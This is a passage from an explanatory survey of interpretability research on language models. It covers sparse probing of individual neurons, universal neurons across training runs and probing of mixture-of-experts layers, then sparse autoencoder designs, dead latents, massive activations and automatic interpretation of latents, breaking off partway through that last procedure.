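Features of a whole passage gave different results. Gurnee and colleagues expected some of these to have their own neurons, because they matter on almost every token and can occur alongside many other features. The probes did find neurons that were each active on most tokens of French text, Go code, or US patent documents, and on little else. Recording the French neuron's activation on every token showed that it did not respond only to French nouns.

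The individual tokens that activate the neurons also suggest what the neurons are for. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B is active on it only in Go code. Such a neuron would let later layers treat the same token differently in different languages.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set one neuron at a time to zero on all tokens and measured the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. Loss rose in the matching context and hardly changed elsewhere. In the 70M model, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French by an average of 8% per sequence. In the 6.9B model, removing one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has 43 times as many neurons, so the smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean that it represents context differently. The two numbers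 may also concern different features, since the further examples of language neurons come from the 70M model and those of document-source neurons come from the 6.9B model.

It is harder to establish whether the neurons are truly monosemantic. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, and the French neuron is active on French names in English text. Both exceptions make sense, but they show that each neuron's feature differs slightly from its label. A neuron could also respond to a second feature so rare that no random sample of text would reveal it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call these neurons only "seemingly" monosemantic.

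A neuron can detect a feature accurately even when the model makes almost no use of the neuron. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed a German-detecting neuron through the training of Pythia 70M. At successive checkpoints, they trained a probe on that neuron alone, then ablated the neuron by fixing its activation at its average on English text, to measure how much the loss on German text rose. By checkpoint 13, the probe identified German text with an F1 score of 0.9. Ablation raised the loss by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, but by over 10% at checkpoint 100.

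In the finished model, the neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens. It also affects later neurons, which complete German phrases only when the German neuron is active. Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on a set of three-token phrases selected because they depended on it.

Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that reached an F1 of 0.85 for German at some point in training. Ablating them one at a time mostly had no noticeable effect on either language. Many lost their high scores soon after gaining them, so the finished model has fewer than 229 good German detectors. Even so, a high F1 was a poor guide to whether the model used a neuron.

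*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in newer multilingual models, zeroing whole groups of neurons specific to a language or culture mainly harmed predictions on text from that language or culture, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect. This supports the selectivity that Gurnee and colleagues found, but it does not show that any single neuron is important.

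### How the results change with model size

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the models' best F1 over all layers at each probe size. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given score, but there were large differences between features. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated in single neurons as models grew, whereas parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some of the simplest surface features, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

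They propose two explanations. One is that models learn features in order of usefulness, so small models already have the common ones, and rarer ones get their own neurons only in larger models. The other is that neurons split into more specific ones in larger models. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in Python and for shouting on the internet. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons in the larger model, even though that model distinguishes more kinds of capitals. A fall in the single-neuron score can therefore mean that the probe's label is too coarse for the larger model. Both explanations fit the results, but the probes alone can't show which applies to a given feature.

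### When several neurons predict better than one

When one neuron predicts a feature poorly and several predict it well, this suggests superposition, but the feature may instead be split across neurons or composed of several features. Gurnee and colleagues use the feature "is an athlete" to explain the alternatives. The model could have a separate neuron for each sport, so that "athlete" is the union of their features. A label may also combine several features, each with its own neuron. For example, "living female soccer player" could be the composition of "living", "female" and "plays soccer". One neuron would then predict it badly and three would predict it well, although all three could be monosemantic.

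| What the model has | Activity on a positive example | What else each neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Several neurons active together | Unrelated things |
| Union | Usually one neuron active, and which one varies | Little outside its own subtype |
| Composition | All the component neurons active together | Other people who share its property |

Checking whether the neurons are active together is enough to identify a union. Gurnee and colleagues found that only one athlete neuron was active for each athlete, which rules out superposition as the explanation. This check can't separate superposition from composition, because the neurons are active together in both cases. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to look at examples that have only some of the properties. For example, a neuron for "female" should also be active on women who have died and women who don't play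 soccer. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons in Pythia 6.9B for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so composition is a realistic possibility.

The distinction still depends on a subjective judgement about whether a neuron's other inputs are related. A model may also combine features over several layers, but each of these probes covers only one layer.

### Checking what one neuron responds to

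Interpreting a neuron only from the passages on which it is most active can be badly misleading. For the neuron that responds to "prime factors", 16 of the top 20 passages from 10 billion tokens of training text contained German words beginning with "Schönhe". A reader who looked only at these passages would have described the neuron as a detector of German word fragments and missed everything else it responds to.

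Averaging the neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary is somewhat more robust. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the athlete neurons and found that most responded to a sport in general, including its players' names. The ice hockey neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada. The original dataset contained only athletes, so it could not have shown whether the neuron responded to hockey players or to Canadians.

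Precision and recall show whether a label is too narrow or too broad for a neuron. The probe for passive verbs in Pythia 6.9B found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun, as in "the letter written yesterday". The probe for verbs found a neuron with high precision and low recall. It was active on many verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives or several other forms. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, though both seem to follow a pattern.

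Polysemanticity can also cause low precision. All of the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, and their extra activations were unrelated to the compound. The score alone doesn't show whether a neuron represents a broader feature or several unrelated ones, so someone has to read the false positives. Most of the paper-title neuron's activations were not on paper titles, but the false positives were on section titles. The original interpretation was therefore largely right, and the neuron seems to represent titles in general.

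The output weights provide a check that doesn't depend on the probing dataset. If $w_{\text{out}}$ is the direction a neuron writes and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into a score for each token, the product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ estimates how the neuron directly changes every token's score. Gurnee and colleagues applied this to neurons active on sentence-ending punctuation. The neurons raised the scores of most capitalised tokens, with words like "Finally" and "However" among the largest increases, and lowered those of most lower-case tokens. The exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help continue web addresses after a full stop.

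This estimate leaves out any effect that passes through later layers, which was a large part of the German neuron's role. Where the estimate does apply, it can contradict the natural reading of a probe. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found late-layer neurons in GPT-2 that lower the probability of a set of tokens, such as years, and that are active far more often when the next token belongs to that set. A probe for "the next token is a year" could well select such a neuron, even though its activation makes the model less likely to produce a year. Their explanation is that the model has other neurons that promote years, and that the two kinds together give a better-calibrated probability.

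### Negative results

Falsehood was one of two kinds of feature that did not have a sparse representation. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish false completions of factual statements from true ones. Probes that used only a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this large probe detected a general reaction to unexpected completions rather than falsehood itself. The result shows that a dense probe can reach 90% accuracy even when there is no small set of neurons to inspect, but it doesn't prove that the models lack a representation of truth.

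The other was prefixes and suffixes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these have no dedicated neurons because they are properties of a single token, which the token's embedding already contains. This explanation looks doubtful because GPT-2 evidently does devote neurons to some properties of single tokens. Later work on that model found that the most common kind of recurring neuron responds to one particular token, and that 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it.

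A neuron that predicts a feature may have little causal effect on the model's output. Probes had found single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to classify people from a few worked examples, ablating those neurons one at a time had very little effect. An earlier layer may have already computed the fact, with the neurons merely responding to it, or other neurons may have served the same function.

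If the neurons are only downstream of the fact, they are the wrong place to intervene. If they are redundant, they matter as a group, and a test that removes one at a time will miss them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of redundancy. It describes a group of six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in which removing any one does almost nothing, but removing several changes the prediction substantially. So a null result from ablating one neuron is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, and a researcher should at least ablate the probe's top few neurons together.

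### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tried to find interpretable neurons without labels. They hypothesized that a neuron is more likely to be monosemantic if several independently trained models share it, and they used GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but five different random seeds.

For each neuron $i$ in one model, they computed the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between its activations and those of every neuron $j$ in another model, over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest. Some correlation would arise even if neurons had no special status, so they subtracted the highest correlation $\bar\rho_{ij}$ that they obtained after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other model. Averaged over the set $M$ of other models, this gives the excess correlation:

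$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small.

Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. They included neurons for single tokens, the previous token, position in the text, grammatical features and topics such as medicine. Their activations also suggested monosemanticity, because they were usually inactive and occasionally very active, whereas the pre-activations of other neurons were roughly normally distributed. Some universal neurons had an identifiable function. For example, one neuron in the last layer made the model's predictions less certain while barely changing the ranking of tokens. It enlarged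 the residual stream just before the final normalisation, so that normalisation shrank the differences between token scores.

The authors conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of a network's behaviour. The small share of universal neurons does suggest this, particularly since models with identical architectures and training data should be the most likely to have matching neurons. But that share isn't an estimate of how many neurons are monosemantic. One model may have a clean neuron for a feature that another model distributes over several neurons, and the clean neuron would then fail the test. Conversely, two neurons could pass by agreeing on common text while responding to different rare features.

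Many universal neurons also had near-duplicates within the same model. The duplicates rarely had identical weights, so they may average out one another's errors or differ on features too rare to affect the correlation.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at the next checkpoint. The paper also reports that ablating all universal neurons changed the model's predictions a great deal, while ablating all the others changed them very little. This would mean that GPT-2 Small hardly needs about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

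### Gated and mixture-of-experts models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) ran the largest test of sparse probing on newer models in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They probed 12 models for 58 features of grammar, LaTeX, code and natural language, using neurons from gated layers. They mainly compared ordinary dense layers with the experts in mixture-of-experts models. Single neurons in the experts often predicted a feature almost perfectly and did much better than those in dense models, but the gap narrowed as the probe used more neurons. Models that send each token to a smaller fraction of their experts did better still. Size alone doesn't explain the advantage, because OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, beat the dense 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

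Dividing the work among experts could reduce superposition, since each expert represents fewer features. But the experiment also gives the experts an advantage. Herbst and colleagues start with 5,000 tokens per feature, half of them positive, and test each expert only on the tokens that the model routes to it. If 95% of an expert's tokens have the feature, a probe that always predicts the feature gets an F1 of 0.97. The samples can also be very small. If a model routes each token to 6% of its experts, the average expert gets about 300 of the 5,000 tokens, of which 75 are for testing. Sparser routing makes the samples smaller, and because the reported score is the best over all experts and layers, this could raise the score even if the neurons were no more monosemantic.

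*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) also finds a wide gap at a single neuron, for features related to personalisation, but it follows the probing method of Herbst and colleagues and may share some of these problems. A fairer comparison would test the dense model's neurons on exactly the tokens that reached the winning expert, and choose that expert on separate data.

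## Training a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations

Sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, are a simple form of sparse dictionary learning. Olshausen and Field developed this approach in the 1990s while studying the visual cortex. It assumes that each activation vector $x$ is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large fixed set:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j g_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0$$

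The researcher knows neither the directions $g_j$ nor the weights $a_j$, and has to infer both from many examples of $x$. If $x$ has 512 dimensions and there are 2,000 directions, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce $x$ exactly. The researcher can solve the problem only by assuming that most weights are zero.

### A test on artificial data

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tried a simple solution in December 2022, in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated vectors from directions they had chosen, with twice as many directions as dimensions and only a few active in each vector. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained a network with one hidden layer to reconstruct the vectors, with a penalty on its hidden activations.

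To score the result, they averaged the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one. The network recovered the true directions almost completely, whether it had as many latents as there were true directions or up to eight times as many. This worked across an almost tenfold range of penalty strengths. The recovery mildly surprised them because a network can reconstruct its input well without finding the right directions, as theirs did when the penalty was too weak. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* later reproduced the result.

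The true directions in a real model are unknown, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for indirect signs of good settings, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same directions. They reasoned that correct dictionaries would agree because there is only one correct set of directions, whereas incorrect dictionaries could differ in many ways. These signs worked on the artificial data. On the MLP activations of a small six-layer transformer, they looked quite different, and dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed. Sharkey later suspected that the networks were undertrained. He also regretted dividing the penalty by the number of latents, which weakened the penalty for larger dictionaries when they needed a stronger one.

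### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, used nearly the same network on Pythia:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^\top c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \sum_i c_i$$

Here $x$ is whichever activation vector the researcher has recorded, which need not be the MLP input. Each row $f_i$ of $M$ is the direction of one latent. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with $f_i$, adds the latent's bias, and applies a ReLU to get the latent's activation, $c_i$. The decoder adds up the directions, each scaled by its latent's activation. The researcher chooses the number of latents in advance, usually as a multiple of the dimension of $x$.

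The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\alpha$ times the sum of the latents' activations. The sum substitutes for the number of active latents, which would measure sparsity more directly but changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it.

Every row of $M$ has length 1. If the rows could grow longer, the network could produce the same reconstruction from smaller activations, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

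The encoder and decoder also share one matrix (tied weights). Cunningham and colleagues expected the direction that detects a feature to be about the same as the direction that represents it. Sharing the matrix also halves the memory needed and leaves only one direction per feature to interpret. It did not hurt performance on the residual stream but somewhat reduced it on MLP activations.

### Three directions in two dimensions

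To see what this network can and cannot do, suppose that training has found three unit directions 120 degrees apart, $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $f_3 = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and that the biases are zero. The dot product of any two of these directions is −½.

If feature 1 is present alone at strength 2, then $x = (2, 0)$. The three readings are 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder returns $(2, 0)$. The reconstruction is exact even though there are more features than dimensions.

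If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 2, then $x = 2f_1 + 2f_2 = (1, \sqrt3)$. Each feature lowers the other's reading by 1, so the readings are 1, 1 and −2. The network activates the right two features, but at half their true strength. The reconstruction is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and the squared error is 1. This is the simultaneous interference that Gurnee and colleagues describe, here occurring in the autoencoder.

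The dictionary can reproduce $x$ perfectly with activations of 2, 2 and 0, but the encoder is too simple to find them, even with weights of its own. Latent 1 should equal 2 when feature 1 occurs alone, with feature 2, or with feature 3. Those three inputs are $(2,0)$, $(1,\sqrt3)$ and $(1,-\sqrt3)$, which don't lie on one line. A linear function that equals 2 at all three must equal 2 everywhere, so the latent would be active on every input.

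The same example shows why the penalty is necessary. The three directions sum to zero, so activations of 3, 1 and 1 reproduce $(2,0)$ as well as activations of 2, 0 and 0 do. The first set adds up to 5 and the second to 2, so the penalty favors the second, sparser set.

But the penalty also distorts the answer. For a feature that is present alone at strength 2, the loss as a function of its activation $c$ is

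$$(2 - c)^2 + \alpha c$$

which is smallest at $c = 2 - \alpha/2$. The best bias is therefore $-\alpha/2$, and with $\alpha = 1$ the network reports 1.5 instead of 2. A feature at strength 10 would lose the same 0.5, while one at strength 0.4 would disappear completely. When features 1 and 2 occur together, this bias raises the squared error from 1 to 2.25. Researchers call the systematic underestimate shrinkage.

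### Training on Pythia's activations

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia over the Pile, a large public collection of text, and saved between 5 and 50 million activation vectors from one layer. They trained on each vector one to three times, which took less than an hour on a single A40 graphics card. As they raised $\alpha$, the number of active latents fell and the error grew, but the curve had no bend to mark a natural setting. They take the smooth curve as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations. That would complicate the goal of finding the features a model really has, though a smooth curve is weak evidence either way.

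Their MLP results were limited by dead latents, which never activated on any text. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to interpret, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons. Using separate encoder and decoder weights reduced the number of dead latents.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) had more success with neuron activations in an easier setting, a one-layer transformer with only 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on these activations and mostly studied one with 4,096. They used 8 billion activation vectors, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues, because more data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret.

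Their autoencoder had separate encoder and decoder matrices and an extra bias $b_d$, which it subtracts from the input and adds back at the end:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\,c + b_d$$

This has become the standard form. During training, they also periodically looked for dead latents, meaning those that had been inactive for many steps, and reset their encoder weights to match examples that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

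Before this, the team had tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. The neurons stayed polysemantic anyway, perhaps because a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and text contains four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. This argument depends on the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, so it doesn't apply to an autoencoder trained on squared error.

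One of the latents found by Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but it makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, 98% of those on which it is strongly active, and 25% of those on which it is barely active. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The latent's direction has weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activations match it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent is inactive on some Arabic text, including the common prefix "al-", but other latents are active there. Bricken and colleagues chose examples like this because they are easy to check, so the examples show what the method can find but are weak evidence about a typical latent.

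They also tried more powerful dictionary learning methods but rejected them, partly because they don't scale and partly because they might be too strong. Recovering sparse weights exactly is NP-hard, and a language model certainly isn't doing that in one layer. A more powerful algorithm might therefore extract features that the model can't access, whereas an autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer. On this view, the error in the 120-degree example is partly desirable. The argument is attractive, but a later layer of a deep model could combine information in ways that a single encoder can't.

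### Gated, TopK and other variants

Most later designs try to get sparsity without shrinkage. The L1 penalty has to act on the decision about whether a latent is active, since that is what makes the code sparse, but it does only harm to the estimate of how active the latent is. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two. For latent $i$,

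$$c_i = \mathbb{1}\left[w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + p_i > 0\right] \times \text{ReLU}\left(e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + q_i\right)$$

The bracket is the gate, which equals 1 or 0, and the other factor sets the size. Both factors use the same direction $w_i$, with different biases $p_i$ and $q_i$ and a scale factor $e^{r_i}$. The penalty applies only to the gate. Since a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, the loss includes another term that trains the gate by reconstructing $x$ from the gate's positive values before thresholding.

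Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that gated autoencoders removed shrinkage on the neuron activations of a one-layer GELU model. At many of the places they tested in larger models, gated autoencoders also needed only half as many active latents as ordinary ones for comparable fidelity. Each training step of a gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more compute, so the researchers gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. They also took a trained ordinary autoencoder, froze its directions and corrected only the sizes of its latent activations. This recovered just a small part of the improvement, so the L1 penalty must have been distorting the directions as well.

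| Variant | Which latents are active | What controls sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Those with a positive reading | Penalty on the sum of activations |
| Gated | Those with a positive gate reading | Penalty on the gate readings only |
| JumpReLU | Those whose reading exceeds a learned threshold | Penalty on the number of active latents |
| TopK | The $k$ with the largest readings on each token | $k$ |
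| BatchTopK | The largest over a whole batch, averaging $k$ per token | $k$ |
| Matryoshka | Depends on which of these rules it uses | As for that rule |

JumpReLU leaves a latent's pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder if its gate and magnitude paths share directions. TopK has no sparsity penalty to tune, but it allows every token the same number of active latents, whether the token is a full stop or a technical term. BatchTopK applies the limit to the whole batch instead, so some tokens get more latents than others. With $k = 64$ and a batch of 4,096 tokens, it keeps the 262,144 largest activations.

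Matryoshka autoencoders change the dictionary instead of the activation rule. They are trained to reconstruct $x$ from, for example, the first 1,000 latents alone, the first 4,000, and all of them. This encourages the early latents to represent general features, which a large dictionary might otherwise split into many specific ones.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that three of these rules come from a single calculation. Suppose the dictionary is fixed and the task is to find sparse activations for one vector $x$. A standard solver starts with every activation at zero, takes a step that reduces the squared error and then applies a correction for sparsity. After one step, the result has the form of an autoencoder's encoder. The correction depends on what the solver penalises:

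- If it penalises the sum of activations, it subtracts a constant from every reading. Subtracting 0.5 turns readings of 3, 0.9 and 0.4 into 2.5, 0.4 and 0.
- If it penalises the number of active latents, the correction is JumpReLU. A threshold of 0.5 gives 3, 0.9 and 0.
- If it allows at most $k$ active latents, the correction is TopK. With $k = 1$, the result is 3, 0 and 0.

So JumpReLU and TopK avoid this kind of shrinkage by construction. The error in the 120-degree example comes from stopping after one step. Without the penalty, a second step would raise the two activations from 1 to 1.5, and a third would raise them to 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. Zhu and colleagues mention encoders with several steps as future work.

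One variant keeps the $k$ latent activations of largest magnitude, whatever their sign, so one latent can represent both "male" and "female". In ordinary designs each concept needs its own latent, because activations can't be negative. The variant might suit the neurons of gated MLP layers, which can be strongly positive or strongly negative, but the experiments with it use the residual stream.

### Why latents die

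A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and can't move towards a useful direction by itself. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that in some models most latents are dead before training begins, though researchers had long treated dead latents as a fault in training.

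The cause is the average activation vector $\mu$. For a latent with encoder direction $w_i$ and biases that start at zero, the reading splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Only the second part depends on the text. Suppose one coordinate of $x$ is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets a constant +10 and is active on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and is never active. Random initialization gives about half of the latents a positive weight on this coordinate and the other half a negative weight.

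Simon and colleagues measure the problem with $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the varying part is roughly normal, the expected share of latents with a negative reading on all of 100,000 samples is

$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is practically zero at $\gamma = 1$, about 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 42% at $\gamma = 20$, and it never exceeds 50%. TopK makes matters worse, because a latent with a positive reading still has to beat its competitors. With 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, a similar formula gives 94% dead at $\gamma = 5$.

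These formulas are for random weights, but they describe real activations fairly well. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents whose readings were always negative and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top $k$.

Training revives some dead latents. Those that are dead because TopK selects other latents recover within about 200,000 steps, as the selected latents' values shrink. Those whose readings are always negative recover only as the bias $b_d$ learns the average vector. At $\gamma = 20$, the bias had covered only about 90% of the distance to that vector after 2 million steps, and at $\gamma$ of 30 or above, 75–90% of all latents were still dead by then. AuxK, a popular remedy that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, mostly prevents further deaths and doesn't make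 the bias learn faster, so it helps at moderate $\gamma$ but does little at high $\gamma$.

Setting the bias to the average from the start is a much better fix. It reduced the initial share of dead latents from 83% to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In ESM3, a centred dictionary of 2,048 latents also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred dictionary four times the size captured 73. Centring failed in one case, the genomic model Evo1, where four directions carry 99% of the variance and most latents can't reach the top $k$. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction fixed the problem.

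This matters less for language models than one might expect from the headline numbers. Simon and colleagues were able to train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried, and centring changed little for GPT-2 and Pythia. But they studied the residual stream. Neuron activations after a GELU are rarely much below zero, so their average could be large compared with their variation. Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoder also had no bias that could absorb an average, which may help to explain its dead latents on MLP activations. Testing this would require measuring $\gamma$ on those activations.

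### Massive activations

Subtracting the average doesn't remove every outlier. Many language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first token, and these values help the attention layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* covers ten models, and in their middle layers a single direction accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream. The paper trains TopK autoencoders with four times as many latents as dimensions and $k = 64$ on 5 million centred activations, and repeats the training with different random seeds.

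The dominant direction inflates reconstruction scores. In GPT-2, it holds 97% of the variance, so an autoencoder that reconstructs it perfectly but misses 14% of the remaining variance leaves only 0.4% of the total variance unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported explained variance is 99.96%, even though 33% of the variance outside that direction is missing.

Researchers commonly measure a latent's importance by how much ablating it raises the model's loss. By this measure, 47 of the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

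TopK doesn't determine how an autoencoder reconstructs the dominant direction. To produce the vector $(10, 0)$, it can use one latent with the direction $(1, 0)$ and an activation of 10. It can also use two latents with the directions $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, each with an activation of 10, whose vertical parts cancel. Both reconstructions are equally good and fit within the limit of 64 latents, so which one the autoencoder learns depends on the random seed. If it learns the pair, ablating one latent leaves a large vertical error from the other. This makes the ablated latent look vital, even though training with another seed might not have produced it.

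An L1 penalty would favor the single latent, because the activations add up to 10 instead of 20. Adding a modest penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in other runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. In older ReLU autoencoders with L1, 95–100% recurred in every model tested. The newer designs removed the penalty because it causes shrinkage, but it had also determined which of several equivalent solutions the autoencoder learned.

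The paper's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred, up from 4–39.5%. The error outside that direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models. If an autoencoder is already trained, much of the benefit can come from excluding latents even slightly aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking. This also gave better latents for intervention. In Pythia-1.4B, changing five latents from the uncorrected top 50 never produced the intended switch between "is" and "are", while changing five from the corrected list produced it in 31.9% of cases.

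The dominant direction had little effect on probe accuracy. The paper fitted logistic regressions to the 20 latents with the highest mutual information, using two sentiment datasets, one news-topic dataset and one emotion dataset. Averaged over the four tasks, accuracy with and without the dominant direction differed by less than one percentage point in every model, and the largest change on any single task was 3.13 points. Probes use latents selected for their relation to a label, so they can exclude the unstable ones, but a ranking by ablation doesn't filter them out this way.

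### Choosing a site, a width and a sparsity

Researchers training an autoencoder first have to choose where in the MLP layer to record activations. Latents trained on neuron activations have a weight on each neuron, so researchers can see which neurons take part in a feature, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic script. Latents trained on the MLP input describe the information available to the neurons, and those trained on the MLP output describe the neurons' combined output. A transcoder, which predicts the output from the input, covers the whole layer. Nearly all the recent evidence on dead latents and massive activations comes from the residual stream, so it is less certain to apply to neuron activations.

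There is no known way to find the correct dictionary width. Results on the artificial data suggest that too many latents are safer than too few, provided the L1 penalty grows with the dictionary. Published dictionaries range from the size of the input to 256 times that. A wider dictionary takes more compute to train and has more latents to interpret. Its nominal size also includes any dead latents, so it can overstate how many are in use.

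The choice of sparsity level is just as unsettled. With L1, researchers train several autoencoders with different penalties and compare them, while with TopK or BatchTopK they set $k$ directly. Fewer active latents make each token easier to explain but leave more of the activation unexplained. The tradeoff curve that Cunningham and colleagues found is smooth, so no sparsity level stands out as the best choice.

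Simon and colleagues recommend starting the bias at the geometric median of the activations, which adds no computation after training. The share of variance along the largest direction is also worth measuring, with and without the first token. Leaving out the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%.

Many researchers don't train their own autoencoders, because several organisations have released large collections, including Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope, Qwen Scope and OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2. Before using one, a researcher should check which vector it reconstructs and how its makers prepared the activations. An autoencoder for the residual stream, for example, has no weights on neurons. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant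 direction with the share left unexplained overall. The two were within about 5% of each other in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's collection, but the share outside the dominant direction was about twice as large in Gemma Scope 2 and 99 times as large in Qwen Scope. The makers of Qwen Scope had removed extreme activations before training, without giving the cutoff. When the test left out roughly the same activations, about 0.8% of the total, the gap almost vanished. A user who feeds every token to the Qwen Scope autoencoders would therefore be including activations of a kind excluded from their training.

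## Testing whether the latents are interpretable and used by the model

A researcher needs to know what text activates a latent, and whether changing the latent changes the model's output, before relying on it. Cunningham and colleagues first described latents automatically, then swapped latent activations between sentences, and then examined a few latents by hand. Most of their tests used residual streams rather than MLP neurons.

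### Automatic interpretation

Reading examples for thousands of latents takes too long, so Cunningham and colleagues adopted a procedure that OpenAI researchers had introduced for neurons earlier in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Record the latent's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
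2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show five of them to GPT-4, along with the activation on each token, and ask it to describe what activates the latent.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments. Five are highly activating, and five are random fragments with at least some variation in activation.
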